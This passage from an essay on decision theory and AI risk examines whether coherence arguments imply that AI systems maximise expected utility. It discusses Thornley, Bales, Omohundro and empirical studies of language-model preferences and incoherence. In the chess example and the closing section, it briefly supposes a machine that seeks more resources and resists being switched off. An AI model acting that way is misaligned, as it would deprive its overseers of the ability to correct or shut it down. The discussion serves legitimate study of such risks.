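The continuity axiom is a problem for the first. An agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk, violates continuity. Its behaviour may look foolish, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, and nobody has a scheme that leaves the agent worse off for certain.

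Elliott Thornley attacked the completeness axiom in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The theorems that AI risk writers cite show that an agent who obeys the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that every other agent will waste resources. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself, as the would-be nurse can, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. But Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour, while Thornley wants to know how a machine will actually decide.

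Bales disputes the second premise by pointing to organisations that survive harsh competition despite inconsistent preferences. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cycles like those that troubled Arrow. Democracies change their preferences when they change governments. Evidently the inconsistency does them little harm, or other benefits outweigh it. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect anyone from fraud, threats or a better-informed trader, which are how people usually lose out in practice. A developer might do better to teach a machine about finance than to spend the same effort making it obey the axioms.

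One of his arguments counts directly against Omohundro's forecast that machines will repair their own inconsistencies. Suppose a machine that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing a successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences, and the successor might then prefer A to C. That successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original machine considers worse.

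The third premise fails because some utility function fits any behaviour once outcomes are described finely enough, as with the man who switched between apples and oranges. To predict anything, one has to say what kind of utility function the machine has. For example, a machine that valued every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, without limit, would have a use for more resources and for staying switched on. That prediction depends on a claim about the machine's goals, which the axioms do not supply.

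A weaker claim survives, which is that competition and training will push machines towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations where inconsistency would leave them worse off. That may be enough to make a machine dangerous if it also has a far-reaching goal. Bales doesn't think people should wait for a better theory before they worry. He recalls that the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 64,000 by 1986, while scientists were only slowly learning about the possibility of a nuclear winter.

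### What language models do

Researchers can now test parts of the prediction on real systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked each model to answer with a single letter for the outcome it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as undecided.

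They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible with the formula

probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of one half each, the model should prefer the better one about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' answers fitted such a scale more closely. The researchers also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

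This is striking in systems that nobody programmed with a utility function. It is weaker evidence that they have complete preferences, because the question did not allow "neither" as an answer, and the would-be nurse would also have named a letter if forced to choose. The absence of cycles shows only that the options can be put in order, as when the shopper prefers tea to coffee. Expected utility also requires consistent choices among gambles.

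*Revealed Rationality*, by the MIT economist Andrews (2026), reviews later tests, which had mixed results. One group found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. Another found that models' stated probabilities do not fully account for their decisions. A third tested models' preferences more severely and found considerable incoherence, and Andrews therefore regards the strength of Mazeika's finding as contested.

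*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes instead of preferences. It examines whether capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal. It divides a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance.

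Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 is right on average, so all its error is scatter and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 12 and 16 has an average squared error of 20. Of that, 16 comes from being 4 too high on average and 4 comes from scatter, so its incoherence is 4/20, or 0.2.

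Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence. This counts against the view that every failure of a capable machine serves a hidden aim. But incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer systematic and erratic mistakes. A burglar who gets in on some nights and fails on others still has the same aim every time, so an erratic record doesn't rule out a steady aim.

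The two results are also compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for single-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence in long stretches of work. A model could have consistent preferences and still fail to act on them coherently over a long task.

### Training models to obey the axioms

The theory might become more accurate if developers trained models to fit it. Andrews proposes testing language models against the axioms and using the size of their violations as a penalty in training. The method doesn't require people to supply correct answers, because it compares a model's responses only with each other.

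For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit per dollar staked from a Dutch book against the model. A model that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.1. The forecaster who always gives Manchester a 1 per cent chance of rain has a penalty of zero.

A second test checks whether a model's spending choices are consistent. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a model spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears when it could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, though the first basket now costs $8. These choices are inconsistent because each time the model passes over a cheaper basket that it chooses on the other occasion. The inconsistency disappears if a basket counts as passed over only when it cost less than 80 per cent of the budget, so the penalty is 0.2. Andrews describes a third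 test, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

Such training would create the pressure towards consistency that Bales doubted would arise by itself, but it would not give a model good aims. Andrews says that "coherence is not enough", since a model could pass every test with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

It might not produce a single agent either. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for consistency only within that role. A model could then pass with a different utility function for each role. Such a model would differ from the machine in the AI risk stories, which pursues one goal in everything it does. Developers would come closer to building that machine if they extended the test across all roles.

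Developers would also have to choose which axioms to enforce. Enforcing Savage's axioms would penalise the popular choices in Ellsberg's experiment, which avoid unknown odds, and Andrews allows that some people might want an AI system to share that wariness. Thornley has proposed a use for incomplete preferences. A machine with no preference between being shut down early and late has no reason to use resources to resist. A developer who wanted such a machine would need to leave those preferences incomplete.
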